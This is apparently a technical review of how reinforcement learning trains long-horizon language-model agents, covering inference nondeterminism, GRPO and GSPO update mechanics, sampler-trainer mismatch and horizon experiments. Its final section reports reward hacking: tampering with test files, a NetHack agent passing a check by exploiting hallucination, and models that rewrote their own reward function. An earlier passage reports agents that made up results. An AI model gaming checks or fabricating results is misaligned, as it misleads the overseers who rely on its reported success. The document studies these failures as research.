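Near-ties occur in ordinary text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers when it received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

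Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because of rounding, the order slightly changes the sum. When the lab used calculations that don't depend on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a widely usable version that takes about 34 percent longer to run. Fixing the order of addition removes one disturbance but leaves the model just as sensitive to others, such as a training update.

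Rounding can also change outcomes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 hardware and batch settings. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. The test has 30 questions, and marking each one right or wrong by coin toss would give about the same spread. With 32-bit numbers, the spread almost disappeared.

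*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of agents, with 60,000 rollouts of agents repairing real software. It used two models with 32 billion parameters and one with 123 billion, in 12 setups that each attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. For the two smaller models, runs first differed at a median of 5 and 9 tokens with normal sampling, and 56 and 32 tokens with temperature 0.

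Temperature 0 delayed the split but didn't make success rates steadier. Their standard deviation across repeats was 1.0 to 1.8 points, no lower than with deliberate randomness. A highly sensitive system would behave this way, because the size of the first disturbance soon stops mattering. But the software tools may also have varied slightly from run to run, so rounding may not be the only cause.

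In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues say this small difference led to the opposite outcomes, but one pair of runs can't establish that. A proper test would restart both runs many times just after the split and compare their success rates.

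### Different texts with the same outcome

In the same data, outcomes often agree even though the texts diverge early. DeepSWE-preview, one of the 32-billion-parameter models, solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on average in one setup. Over five attempts, it solved 15.5 percent of the tasks every time and 47.1 percent never, so the outcome was the same all five times for about 63 percent of tasks. If every attempt had had an independent 34.4 percent chance of success, that share would have been only about 13 percent. For the 123-billion-parameter Devstral-2, the observed share was 73 percent, compared with 11 percent under independence.

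So the path the agent happened to take had little effect on the outcome of most tasks, but it did matter for the remaining 37 and 27 percent.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) directly compared several kinds of variation. Six models each attempted 19 short office tasks, such as looking up a colleague's address and sending an email. They attempted each task ten times at temperature 1, using simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same request.

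Fewer than 5 percent of the final messages matched word for word. The tool sequences were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The inputs to the tools, such as search terms, scored 0.69. Variation in the tool sequence predicted failure, with agents correct 90 percent of the time where the sequence was consistent and 61 percent where it was less consistent. Variation in the inputs did not predict failure.

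The scoring required the agent to use certain tools, which explains part of this link. Yagubyan also found that 60 percent of first differences occurred in the first two steps. But most tasks took only two or three tool calls, so this is weak evidence about long rollouts.

Agreement on content can also hide differences in outcome. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated clinical tasks with two models, and the runs usually diverged at the first step. When the agents placed medical orders, the clinical content hardly ever differed. But in some runs the agent placed no order, usually because it declared itself finished too early, which left the patient without a referral or other order.

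Results vary more between runs on harder tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, found the largest differences on complex tasks that span several applications. The study attributes this to these tasks having more decisions at which runs can diverge. Another reason may be that agents almost always succeed at easy tasks, which leaves little room for variation. Even frontier agents succeeded in all three attempts less than half the time on the hardest tasks of CAR-bench, another agent benchmark, according to *Skill Roulette* (2026).

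*Divergent Paths* (2026) comes closer to locating the point where a rollout succeeds or fails. It took rollouts from a simulated clinic, on cases the agent sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and resampled only the final diagnosis ten times. The result mostly stayed the same, so the earlier questions and tests had largely determined it. One early choice may have decided the result, or many ordinary choices may have added up. Resampling from several earlier points would distinguish these explanations.

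### How feedback corrects a rollout

Agent rollouts can converge on similar outcomes because the environment gives feedback on mistakes. For example, a failing test alerts a coding agent to a bug regardless of the wording that led to it.

Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of damaging its work at each step. If it never repairs the damage, about 95 percent of its rollouts are damaged after 300 steps. If it has a 20 percent chance of repairing existing damage at each step, the share levels off at just under 5 percent. A rollout that was damaged 20 steps ago is then only about one percentage point more likely to be damaged now than one that was undamaged at that point. The texts of the two rollouts still differ, but the early mistake has almost no remaining effect on the outcome.

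Real agents do not always use feedback. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) presented the same tool errors in different ways to 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using exactly reproducible greedy decoding. When a temporary failure appeared in the ordinary tool output, five of the six models in the first experiment retried in at most 37 percent of cases. When a separate note described the error and replaced the failed exchange, the same five models almost always did the right thing.

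That format had a serious drawback for another model, Llama-3.3-70B, which normally stopped after 95 percent of the errors it could not fix. It stopped after only 2 percent when the note replaced the failed exchange, but after all of them when the exchange stayed in place and the note followed in a new message. An agent's ability to recover can therefore depend on formatting unrelated to the task.

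Automatically adding such notes raised success on ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. In a small test with a coding agent whose data source refused access, none of the 12 runs with notes produced a results file. Without notes, the agent made up results in 33 percent of runs with one model and 50 percent with another.

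The notes had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark that scores the final state after several rounds of requests. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not be enough to change that state. Feedback also can't correct a mistake it doesn't reveal, so if a wrong figure passes every check, later steps build on it.

### Models that respond to each other

Some agents work with other models, whose replies also depend on what the agent writes. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, ran two copies of GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters, for 200 rounds. When only one copy received the other's messages, about 25 percent of the receiving copy's outputs fell into one category, compared with about 4 percent for an isolated copy. In a separate test, reversing the order of five questions produced very different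 answers.

The order of questions clearly matters in such exchanges, but reversing five questions is a large change, and chaos means sensitivity to small changes. The study measured neither a Lyapunov exponent nor task success.

Studies of discussion among models often find convergence. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), models that revised their answers over several rounds settled within the range of their underlying beliefs. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that the text interacting models write becomes increasingly similar in meaning. This convergence is the opposite of chaos, though the models may converge on a wrong answer.

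### The claim that long reasoning collapses

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, argue that chaos puts a limit on how long a language model can reason. In their model, each step of reasoning adds a random error with variance σ², and each later step multiplies existing errors by e^λ. Reasoning fails when the total variance exceeds a threshold Ψ, which happens after about

N* = (1/2λ) · ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

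steps. The limit depends heavily on λ, as the following values for Ψ = 100σ² show.

| λ | Steps before failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 55 |
| 0 | 100 |
| −0.01 | No limit |

In the last case, the errors shrink fast enough that their total variance levels off at about 50σ². So the argument requires a positive λ, which Li, Wu and colleagues did not measure. They assume that errors expand in complex tasks because the model elaborates on ideas.

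They use attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text, as a stand-in for λ. But high attention entropy may mean that the model is confused or that it is checking its work. Their theory also treats any departure from one ideal sequence of hidden states as an error, although two correct proofs can have little in common.

In their experiments on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, accuracy held up for chains of fewer than 20 steps and then fell below 10 percent. Harder problems tend to need longer chains, so this drop could occur even if errors did not grow. The researchers also built a system that summarizes the reasoning and restarts from the summary when attention entropy has accumulated. It improved results, which suggests that clearing earlier text can help. Clearing text would also help if the model simply lost track of long texts,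 without any exponential growth of errors.

The reported scores are also hard to reconcile. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scores 12.5 percent on Omni-MATH in one table. In another, Llama 3.1 scores 76.8 percent at the same size and 42.5 percent with 8 billion parameters. The ten models in the main tests all date from 2024 or earlier. Long reasoning can go wrong, but this study provides little evidence that chaos is the cause.

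### How much of premise 4 the evidence supports

Language models are sensitive to small changes, but nobody has shown that agents built on them are chaotic. Researchers have examined how tiny differences in hidden states grow, but only in models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They have tracked how texts diverge in models with up to 235 billion. Among models of known size, the largest used in repeated runs with measured outcomes has 123 billion. Studies of larger commercial models mostly report how often runs agree, at temperatures where random sampling alone would make the runs diverge.

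None of these studies measured how the effect of one early change on the chance of success depends on the number of steps that follow. Researchers could measure this by changing a single token early in a rollout, restarting many times from both versions, and comparing the success rates at different horizons. If the rates were the same, the change would only add noise, which training can average out. If they differed consistently, as they might after a good or bad choice of tool, training could use the difference. Optimization would suffer if success rates jumped unpredictably between near-synonyms such as "search" and "check", because what the model learned from one rollout would then be of little use in the next.

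## How the training signal reaches language-model agents over long rollouts

Part of Premise 4 is also that developers train important agents *through* their dynamics, in a way that makes chaos matter. For language-model agents, this claim is easier to check than whether the dynamics are chaotic, because researchers publish the update rules.

### One update, step by step

Many current methods are variants of GRPO, the score-function method that compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. In the form of GRPO that Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, describe, one update works as follows:

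1. The model attempts the task several times, say eight, drawing its tokens at random.
2. A test program scores each rollout, with 1 if the bug is gone and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight succeed.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.
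4. For every token that the model wrote, the program computes the gradient of the token's log-probability and multiplies it by the rollout's advantage. It averages these products and moves the parameters in the resulting direction.

The update acts through the *logits*, the numbers that the model converts into token probabilities. Suppose the agent wrote "search" in a successful rollout, and the model had given this word a probability of 0.6. The gradient pushes the word's logit up with strength 1.73 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.69. In a failed rollout, it pushes the logit down with strength 0.23 for the same choice. A token that had a probability of 0.999 gets almost no push either way.

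Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so the update also makes a successful agent's wasted steps more likely.

### Where backpropagation stops

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each step appends a token to it. A small change in the parameters θ changes the probability of every token, but a sampled token can only stay the same or switch to a different one. Gradients therefore can't pass through sampled tokens or tool replies.

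Once the rollout has ended, the training program treats the whole text as fixed data, tool replies included. It runs the model over this text and computes the probability of each token that the model wrote. The log-probability of the agent's choices is a sum,

log π(token 1) + log π(token 2) + … + log π(token T),

in which each probability depends on the text before that token. The gradient is a sum of T separate gradients. None of them describes how token 1 altered the situation that the agent faced at token 2, and that influence reaches the update only through the final score.

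Each of the T gradients does need backpropagation, but through the layers of the network. Attention lets the derivative for one token reach the computations for earlier tokens, and every such jump also goes at least one layer down. In the 48-layer model that Zheng and colleagues trained, no chain is therefore longer than 48 layers, whether the rollout has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. The long product of Jacobians that ruined the Ant's gradient doesn't arise. (A recurrent language model could be an exception, because it passes a hidden state from token to token and training may differentiate through that state.)

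The same applies when several models work in sequence. In *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a system in which one agent turns a question into search queries, another selects useful results and a third writes the answer. The queries influence everything that follows, but no gradient connects the agents. Instead, the training program scores the answers and passes the average score back to the earlier steps, which the paper calls "backward reward propagation". For example, if one set of queries led to two answers with scores of 0.4 and 0.8, the queries get 0.6.

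So the second half of premise 4 fails for these agents, at least in the sense that premise 2 requires. If an agent is highly sensitive to its early choices, rollouts that begin almost identically will score 0 in some cases and 1 in others. But the variance of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, however sensitive the agent is.

### One score for thousands of choices

The gradient still gets noisier as rollouts get longer, because one score multiplies all T terms of the sum. Under the bound derived earlier, the number of rollouts needed grows in proportion to T.

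Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this dependence directly. At every step, a network saw a random handwritten digit and earned a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. The steps had nothing to do with each other, so each reward really belonged to one action. The researchers made the algorithm spread the credit for each reward over earlier actions as well, with an effective horizon h between 1 and 256. Their theory predicts a gradient variance of roughly

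A + B·(h + 1/h − 2),

where A is the noise inherent in the task and B reflects credit given to the wrong actions. At h = 1, the second term is zero.

The number of steps needed to reach 99 percent accuracy increased almost linearly with the horizon h, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. This is unusually clean evidence that the amount of data required grows linearly with the horizon when nothing else changes. But in this task no action affects a later state, and the agent doesn't have to discover useful sequences of actions, as a real agent would.

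*From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of credit assignment, warns against treating such results as a general law. The variance also depends on how the gradients of different choices correlate, on the baseline and on which rollouts the agent produces. The survey also mentions the "echo trap", a failure under sparse feedback in which agents settle into repetitive, safe behaviour.

GRPO's baseline is a particular weakness on long tasks. As *From Outcomes to Actions* points out, GRPO compares every step with the average score from the start of the task, although the agent's chance of success changes along the way. Suppose the coding agent has a 25 percent chance of success at the start and a 90 percent chance once it has found the bug at step 150. If it then succeeds, the later steps get +0.75 (before division by the standard deviation), whereas a baseline that accounted for the progress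 would give them +0.10. If it fails, they get −0.25 instead of −0.90. These errors mostly cancel over many rollouts, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But they add noise to each update, which a critic like the one used to train T1 can reduce.

The same paper argues that the variance of an action's final return can grow exponentially with the horizon. This can't be right for a pass-or-fail score, because the variance of a score that is either 0 or 1 is at most 0.25.

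### Judging each step in hindsight

Several methods try to give each step its own credit. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own model as the judge. After a successful rollout, the training program adds the outcome to the prompt and measures how probable the model now finds each past action. An action that becomes more probable in the light of success presumably contributed to it. In theory, its credit should be multiplied by

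(probability of the action given the outcome) / (probability of the action beforehand).

The method adds a term based on this multiplier to the ordinary GRPO advantage. In successful rollouts, it discards negative corrections so that a wrong judgement can't lower the advantage of a step that may have helped.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, rose from 66.1 percent under GRPO to 73.8 percent. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, it rose from 77.6 to 91.4 percent, and to 96.9 percent when the program also spread credit over neighbouring steps.

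The gains are large, but the reason for them is less certain than the theory suggests. An action's multiplier should be its hindsight probability divided by its probability beforehand. That earlier probability is hard to compute, so the method divides by the average hindsight probability of all actions in the rollout instead. If that average is 0.5, a routine action with a probability of 0.9 both before and after the outcome is known gets a multiplier of 1.8, although the outcome revealed nothing about it. A decisive action whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 should get a multiplier of 4 but gets 0.8. The method may therefore work partly by favouring predictable actions, which could help on household tasks with a fixed order of steps and hurt on tasks that need an unusual idea.

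### Products of importance ratios

The update described above is correct only for rollouts from the current version of the model. Generating rollouts is slow, so developers often use each batch for several updates. Zheng and colleagues divided each batch into four parts and updated the model after each one, so from the second part onward the model differed from the one that generated the rollouts. The standard correction uses the *importance ratio*, which is the probability of a token under the new model divided by its probability under the old one.

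These per-token ratios multiply over a whole rollout. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with standard deviation σ, their sum after T tokens has variance σ²T. Some rollouts then get enormous weights and most get almost none. If the sum is roughly normally distributed, the effective share of usable rollouts is e^(−σ²T).

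| Tokens in the rollout | Usable share, σ = 0.01 | Usable share, σ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 91% |
| 20,000 | 14% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 41% |

With σ = 0.01, a batch of 100,000 rollouts of 100,000 tokens each would be worth about five.

The usable share of samples decays exponentially with the horizon T, which makes this the closest analogue of the exploding gradient in language-model training. The rate depends on how far the policy moves between sampling and updating, not on the environment, and developers can reduce that movement by taking smaller update steps or sampling more often. To keep the usable share constant, σ, which measures the movement, has to shrink only as 1/√T.

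Developers avoid the full product of the token ratios and accept some bias. GRPO corrects each token with its own ratio and ignores the ratios of earlier tokens, so it doesn't account for how likely the new model would have been to reach that point. It also clips the ratios, and in the runs by Zheng and colleagues, a token in a successful rollout stopped contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeded 1.27. For failed rollouts, clipping sets no upper limit, so a single token can still get a very large weight.

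Zhang, Ye and colleagues propose multiplying the ratios only up to the current token t, since the ratios for later tokens add noise without correcting anything. They prove this is unbiased if a token's credit depends only on the text up to that token. But in their experiments the credit is the final score, which also depends on later tokens generated by the old model, so some bias remains. They also clip the product, with limits that widen as √t.

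Zheng and colleagues' group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) gives the whole rollout one weight, the geometric mean of its ratios. With σ = 0.01 and 10,000 tokens, averaging reduces the spread of the log ratio to 0.0001, which is why GSPO clips so close to 1, at 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above. GSPO learned faster than GRPO on mathematics and programming, even though it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens.

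*ReSPO* (2026) explains that GSPO introduces a length-dependent bias by averaging the log-ratio over tokens. If two rollouts of 100 and 10,000 tokens both have an average log-ratio of 0.001, the new model is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to write the shorter rollout and about 22,000 times as likely to write the longer one. GSPO gives both a weight of 1.001.

GSPO may work because of its clipping rather than its weights. When *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weights and kept only the clipping, the learning curves with and without them mostly overlapped. This is plausible because weights so close to 1 hardly change the update. If so, GSPO is stable because it ignores rollouts whose probability under the model has changed too much since they were sampled, and it hardly corrects the others.

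### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Importance ratios can differ from 1 even when the model hasn't changed. Developers generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same parameters, but they round differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

This can ruin a training run. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four GRPO runs on a 14-billion-parameter model that used tools over several turns. In all four, the gradient suddenly exploded and the reward collapsed. No derivative passed through the tools, so differentiating through them can't have been the cause. Old data can't explain all four collapses either, because some of the runs used each batch for only one update.

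*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the best evidence that the mismatch itself is the cause. It compares vLLM, a widely used sampler, with a sampler built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly. Both were tested under a plain score-function method on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while with the matching sampler it kept rising and reached 0.753.

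The researchers also checked in a smaller model whether updates had the intended effect. Over the first ten steps with vLLM, 17.3 percent of token probabilities had moved in the wrong direction after the update, compared with none when the programs matched.

Tiny numerical differences between the sampler and the trainer destroy the run by causing small errors in the update, repeated over hundreds of updates. Within a rollout, the differences mostly add up rather than multiply as they would under chaos. This is because the trainer computes probabilities for text the sampler has already written, so the two programs never continue from different texts.

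An exact correction is possible in principle, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows why it works badly. The programs' probabilities differ sharply on a few tokens, and the correction gives these tokens very large weights. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, exact correction raised the bound on the gradient's error more than twentyfold compared with no correction. The paper's method caps the weights, with a tighter cap for tokens about which the model is confident. It had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models tested. The cap brings back some bias, as clipping does.

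Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. The older FP16 number format is more precise than BF16, the usual 16-bit format. The lowest number above 1 that FP16 can represent is 1.00098, compared with 1.0078 for BF16. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that switching to FP16 made training more stable across several algorithms and model families.

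But rounding probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), the mismatch grows during training along with gradient noise, and a surge in response length gives early warning of a collapse. Lowering the learning rate when the surge appeared stabilized training. If mismatch and noise reinforce each other, the unstable process is the sequence of updates, which is a different dynamical system from the agent's rollout.

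### Groups in which every rollout fails

GRPO learns only from differences in score among the rollouts in a group. If all the rollouts fail, every score equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the update contains no information about the task.

Long tasks make this much more common. Suppose an agent must get every step right, and each step succeeds with probability 0.99. With 16 rollouts per group, the chance that at least one succeeds is as follows.

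| Steps | Success rate of one rollout | Groups with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 0.66% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.07% |

At 1,000 steps, only about one group in 1,450 produces any signal. This decay is again exponential and again unrelated to derivatives. It is much slower for agents that can notice and repair their mistakes, because they don't need every step to go right.

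Partial credit helps, such as a score that counts how many tests pass. Another remedy is to start with short tasks. *h1* (2025) joined simple mathematics problems into chains and trained models on one problem, then two, and so on up to five, with each stage continuing from the previous stage's model. The models also improved on long-input tasks they had not been trained on. Each answer had at most 1,536 tokens, which is short for an agent.

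### Experiments that vary the horizon

Long tasks usually differ from short ones in other ways too, so it is harder to tell whether length itself hurts training. The most careful evidence comes from *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025). Its agents learned from up to a billion recorded steps for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks. Standard methods often stopped improving far below a perfect success rate, and using networks with up to 591 million parameters didn't fix this.

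To find the cause, they built an artificial task, a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions. At each position, one of two actions is right and the other sends the agent back to the start. A network learned to predict the return after each action. One version updated each prediction using the prediction one step later, and the other used the prediction 64 steps later. The correct predictions were the same for both versions, so the task was equally hard for both.

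The one-step version deteriorated faster as the lock got longer. Its predictions agreed well with those at neighbouring positions but were far from the truth. The errors were larger further from the end because small errors at each link of the chain had accumulated. With 4,096 positions, one-step learning needs about 4,096 links, compared with 64 for 64-step learning.

On the robot tasks, looking further ahead or dividing a task into subgoals helped substantially, though no method mastered all four tasks. The result is strong evidence that value learning gets harder as the horizon grows, which is a concern for any method that relies on a critic. GRPO has no critic, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

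In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the horizon, or maximum number of steps per rollout, for language-model agents trained with GRPO. They tested the agents on AppWorld, where tasks span several everyday apps, and BFCL, a test of calling software functions. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Trained with up to 15 steps | Trained with up to 50 steps |
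|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 7 billion | 21.5 | 31.1 |
| AppWorld | 14 billion | 56.6 | 65.8 |
| BFCL | 7 billion | 66.9 | 60.4 |
| BFCL | 14 billion | 68.8 | 64.1 |

The longer limit helped on AppWorld, whose tasks need more steps, and hurt on BFCL, where the smaller model's training also became unstable. On BFCL, the larger model's chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts hardly changed (74.1 against 73.6 percent), so it could still solve about as many tasks, but less reliably.

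Raising the limit on steps, unlike lengthening the task, extends only the rollouts that have not finished, and early in training most of those are failing. *Long-MDR* (2026) makes this point about research agents, whose developers raised the limit gradually to 75 turns as the agent improved. A comparison run with 75 turns from the start got worse with further training. Because that run trained the agent to match another model's token probabilities, the decline can't be explained by all the steps in a rollout sharing one final score.

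Zhang, Meng and colleagues adjusted the limit automatically, setting it a little above the length of most successful rollouts. This gave the best results for both model sizes on both benchmarks.

Cutting the horizon too far also hurts performance. When *LexiHorizon* (2026) halved a search agent's token limit during training, from 128,000 to 64,000, the share of rollouts with a valid answer fell from 99.88 to 66.97 percent because many searches ran out of tokens. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) notes that a model rewarded only for answers within a short limit learns to stop near that limit, even when a harder problem later needs more reasoning. To avoid this, the paper changes how the model generates text, so that a long computation looks to the model like the short ones it trained on.

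*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) tested how well training on short tasks carries over to longer ones. After learning from correct examples of four-step tasks, a small model completed every four-step task but only 25 percent of eight-step tasks and none with 16 steps. On steps beyond the fourth in the eight-step tasks, it chose correctly 68.8 percent of the time when given a correct history. If errors were independent, it would get four such steps right in a row about 22 percent of the time, so ordinary accumulation of errors nearly explains the 25 percent completion rate without any exponential sensitivity. According to the paper, longer tasks also gave the model more material to keep track of, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

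### Agents trained on very long rollouts

Developers train some agents, such as T1 and DR Tulu 2 (the terminal and research agents from the first section), on rollouts far longer than those in the controlled experiments. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent for tasks such as reproducing a research paper, which take about ten times as many turns as fixing a bug. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports training a trillion-parameter reasoning model with reinforcement learning, using a filter that drops tokens whose probabilities under the sampler and the trainer differ too much.

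These agents show that outcome-based training can work beyond a few hundred steps, at least with some methods. It is much less clear how much the long horizon hindered their training, because their developers changed several things at once. KLong's rollouts don't fit into the model's memory, so its developers split them into pieces and lengthened the tasks in stages. T1's developers used a critic and a score that gave partial credit. Reports on such agents rarely include a comparison with an otherwise identical agent trained on shorter rollouts, and failed runs are seldom published. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, still treats it as an open question whether reliability over long horizons improves with scale at all.

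## Which behaviours training on long rollouts can shape

According to the argument from chaos, end-to-end training can reliably shape only behaviours whose effects do not depend on fine detail over long stretches of a rollout. The argument applies to training that involves long products of Jacobians. Language-model training avoids these products, so the argument does not support this conclusion for language-model agents, though the conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

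Training on outcomes amounts to a comparison. An agent that draws its actions at random behaves a certain way in some rollouts and not in others, and a score-function method makes the better-scoring kind more likely. The comparison is reliable under three conditions:

1. The behaviour changes the average return, taken over the randomness the agent trains with.
2. The change is large enough to detect with the rollouts available.
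3. The agent produces the behaviour at least occasionally, since training can't reinforce what never happens.

Chaos can break the first two conditions by scrambling an action's effect until the average hardly depends on the action. A behaviour can also fail them without chaos.

### How many rollouts an effect takes

Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its rollouts, and a certain behaviour raises this to 51 percent. Each score is 0 or 1 with a variance of 0.25, so if n rollouts show the behaviour and n don't, the difference between their average scores has a variance of 0.5/n. A standard test, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real effect, needs the effect to be 2.8 times the typical error. This gives

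n = 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

rollouts of each kind. Neither the horizon nor the Lyapunov exponent appears in the formula, so chaos raises the number only if it shrinks the effect. (Estimating the effects of all T choices at once is harder, which is why gradient noise still grows with T.)

Rare behaviours take many more rollouts, because few rollouts contain them:

| Effect on the success rate | Total rollouts if half show the behaviour | Total rollouts if 1 percent show it |
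|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 780 | 20,000 |
| 1 point | 78,000 | 2 million |
| 0.1 points | 7.8 million | 200 million |

Training updates the parameters after every batch without running such a test first. Small changes in the same direction add up while the noise partly cancels, so the table applies better to a whole training run than to a single update. A run with 500 updates of 1,000 rollouts each could shape a common behaviour worth one point, but probably not one worth a tenth of a point. On very long tasks, even one point can be impractical. *KLong* reports that a single task can take more than 12 hours, and 78,000 rollouts of that length would take over a century of agent time.

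### Four contrasting behaviours

**Checking one's work** meets all three conditions. A coding agent can rerun its tests many times in a rollout, and doing so helps with almost any bug. The habit is valuable because errors cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents got the next step wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. Some of the clustering probably comes from difficult stretches of a task, where several steps would go wrong anyway. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier errors, so catching one error probably prevents others.

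Outcome rewards can strengthen this kind of checking. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final verdict on a piece of work, but the models also got better at finding the first wrong step. On agent rollouts, average gains ranged from 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points across three models. Gains were larger in mathematics, where a wrong answer usually comes from a wrong step, whereas an agent can also fail by leaving something out.

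**A plan that works only if every detail goes right** usually fails the first or third condition. The two-propeller quadrotor probably failed the first, even though it isn't chaotic. In the same study, Wang and colleagues started from a policy close to one that works and trained a double pendulum, which can be chaotic, to balance upright within 50 rounds of updates. Balancing's tolerance for small errors mattered more here than chaos.

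For a language-model agent, the usual obstacle is exploration. If a plan is rewarded only when 40 two-way choices are all right, random choices succeed about once in a trillion rollouts. Agents can write long programs in which most lines have to be right, but they can use compilers and tests to find mistakes along the way, so they need to learn to respond to errors rather than memorize a sequence. Chaos is the main obstacle when an early action must produce an exact result much later and the agent cannot make corrections in between.

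**A rare harm long after the act** gives a very weak training signal. Suppose an agent frees disk space by deleting backups, and this ruins one rollout in 10,000. Detecting the effect in the success rate would take about 390 million rollouts with the deletion and as many without it. If the developers record lost data separately, about 78,000 of each are enough, because ordinary failures no longer obscure the harm. If somebody needs the backup only after the rollout has ended, the reward is wrong because the return omits the harm, and no number of rollouts is enough.

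For example, *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer systems, counts it as an exploit if an agent deliberately restores a service only temporarily to pass the checks, instead of fixing it durably.

**A trait that barely affects reward**, such as the tone of an agent's working notes, also gives training too weak a signal to steer it. Training or selection can evidently still move such a trait as a side effect of something else, in a direction that nobody chose. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) repeatedly rewrote the software around a model and selected the versions with the best grades. The agents' rate of gaming the score fell on a different kind of task, which the grade had never measured. The study doesn't identify which rewrites caused this.

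### Behaviours that training shapes reliably but nobody wants

The three conditions concern the return, so they apply equally to *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that earns a high score without doing the task. Reward hacking often meets the conditions better than honest work does. For example, editing a test file takes a few steps, works for many tasks and can turn a certain failure into a pass.

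GRPO reinforces a lone exploit more strongly on harder tasks, where fewer honest attempts succeed. Suppose seven of eight rollouts attempt a task honestly and fail, while the eighth tampers with the test and passes. The tampering rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest one gets −0.38. If one honest attempt had also succeeded, the two successful rollouts would have got +1.73 each.

Better exploration can find exploits as well as solutions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a character called the Oracle in the game NetHack. The reward function checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. The agent found that it could pass this check while its character was hallucinating, because the symbol could then appear where there was no Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because its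 search method was stronger.

Gaming can also spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1 percent of cases, but neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training for harmlessness eliminated it. The review cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

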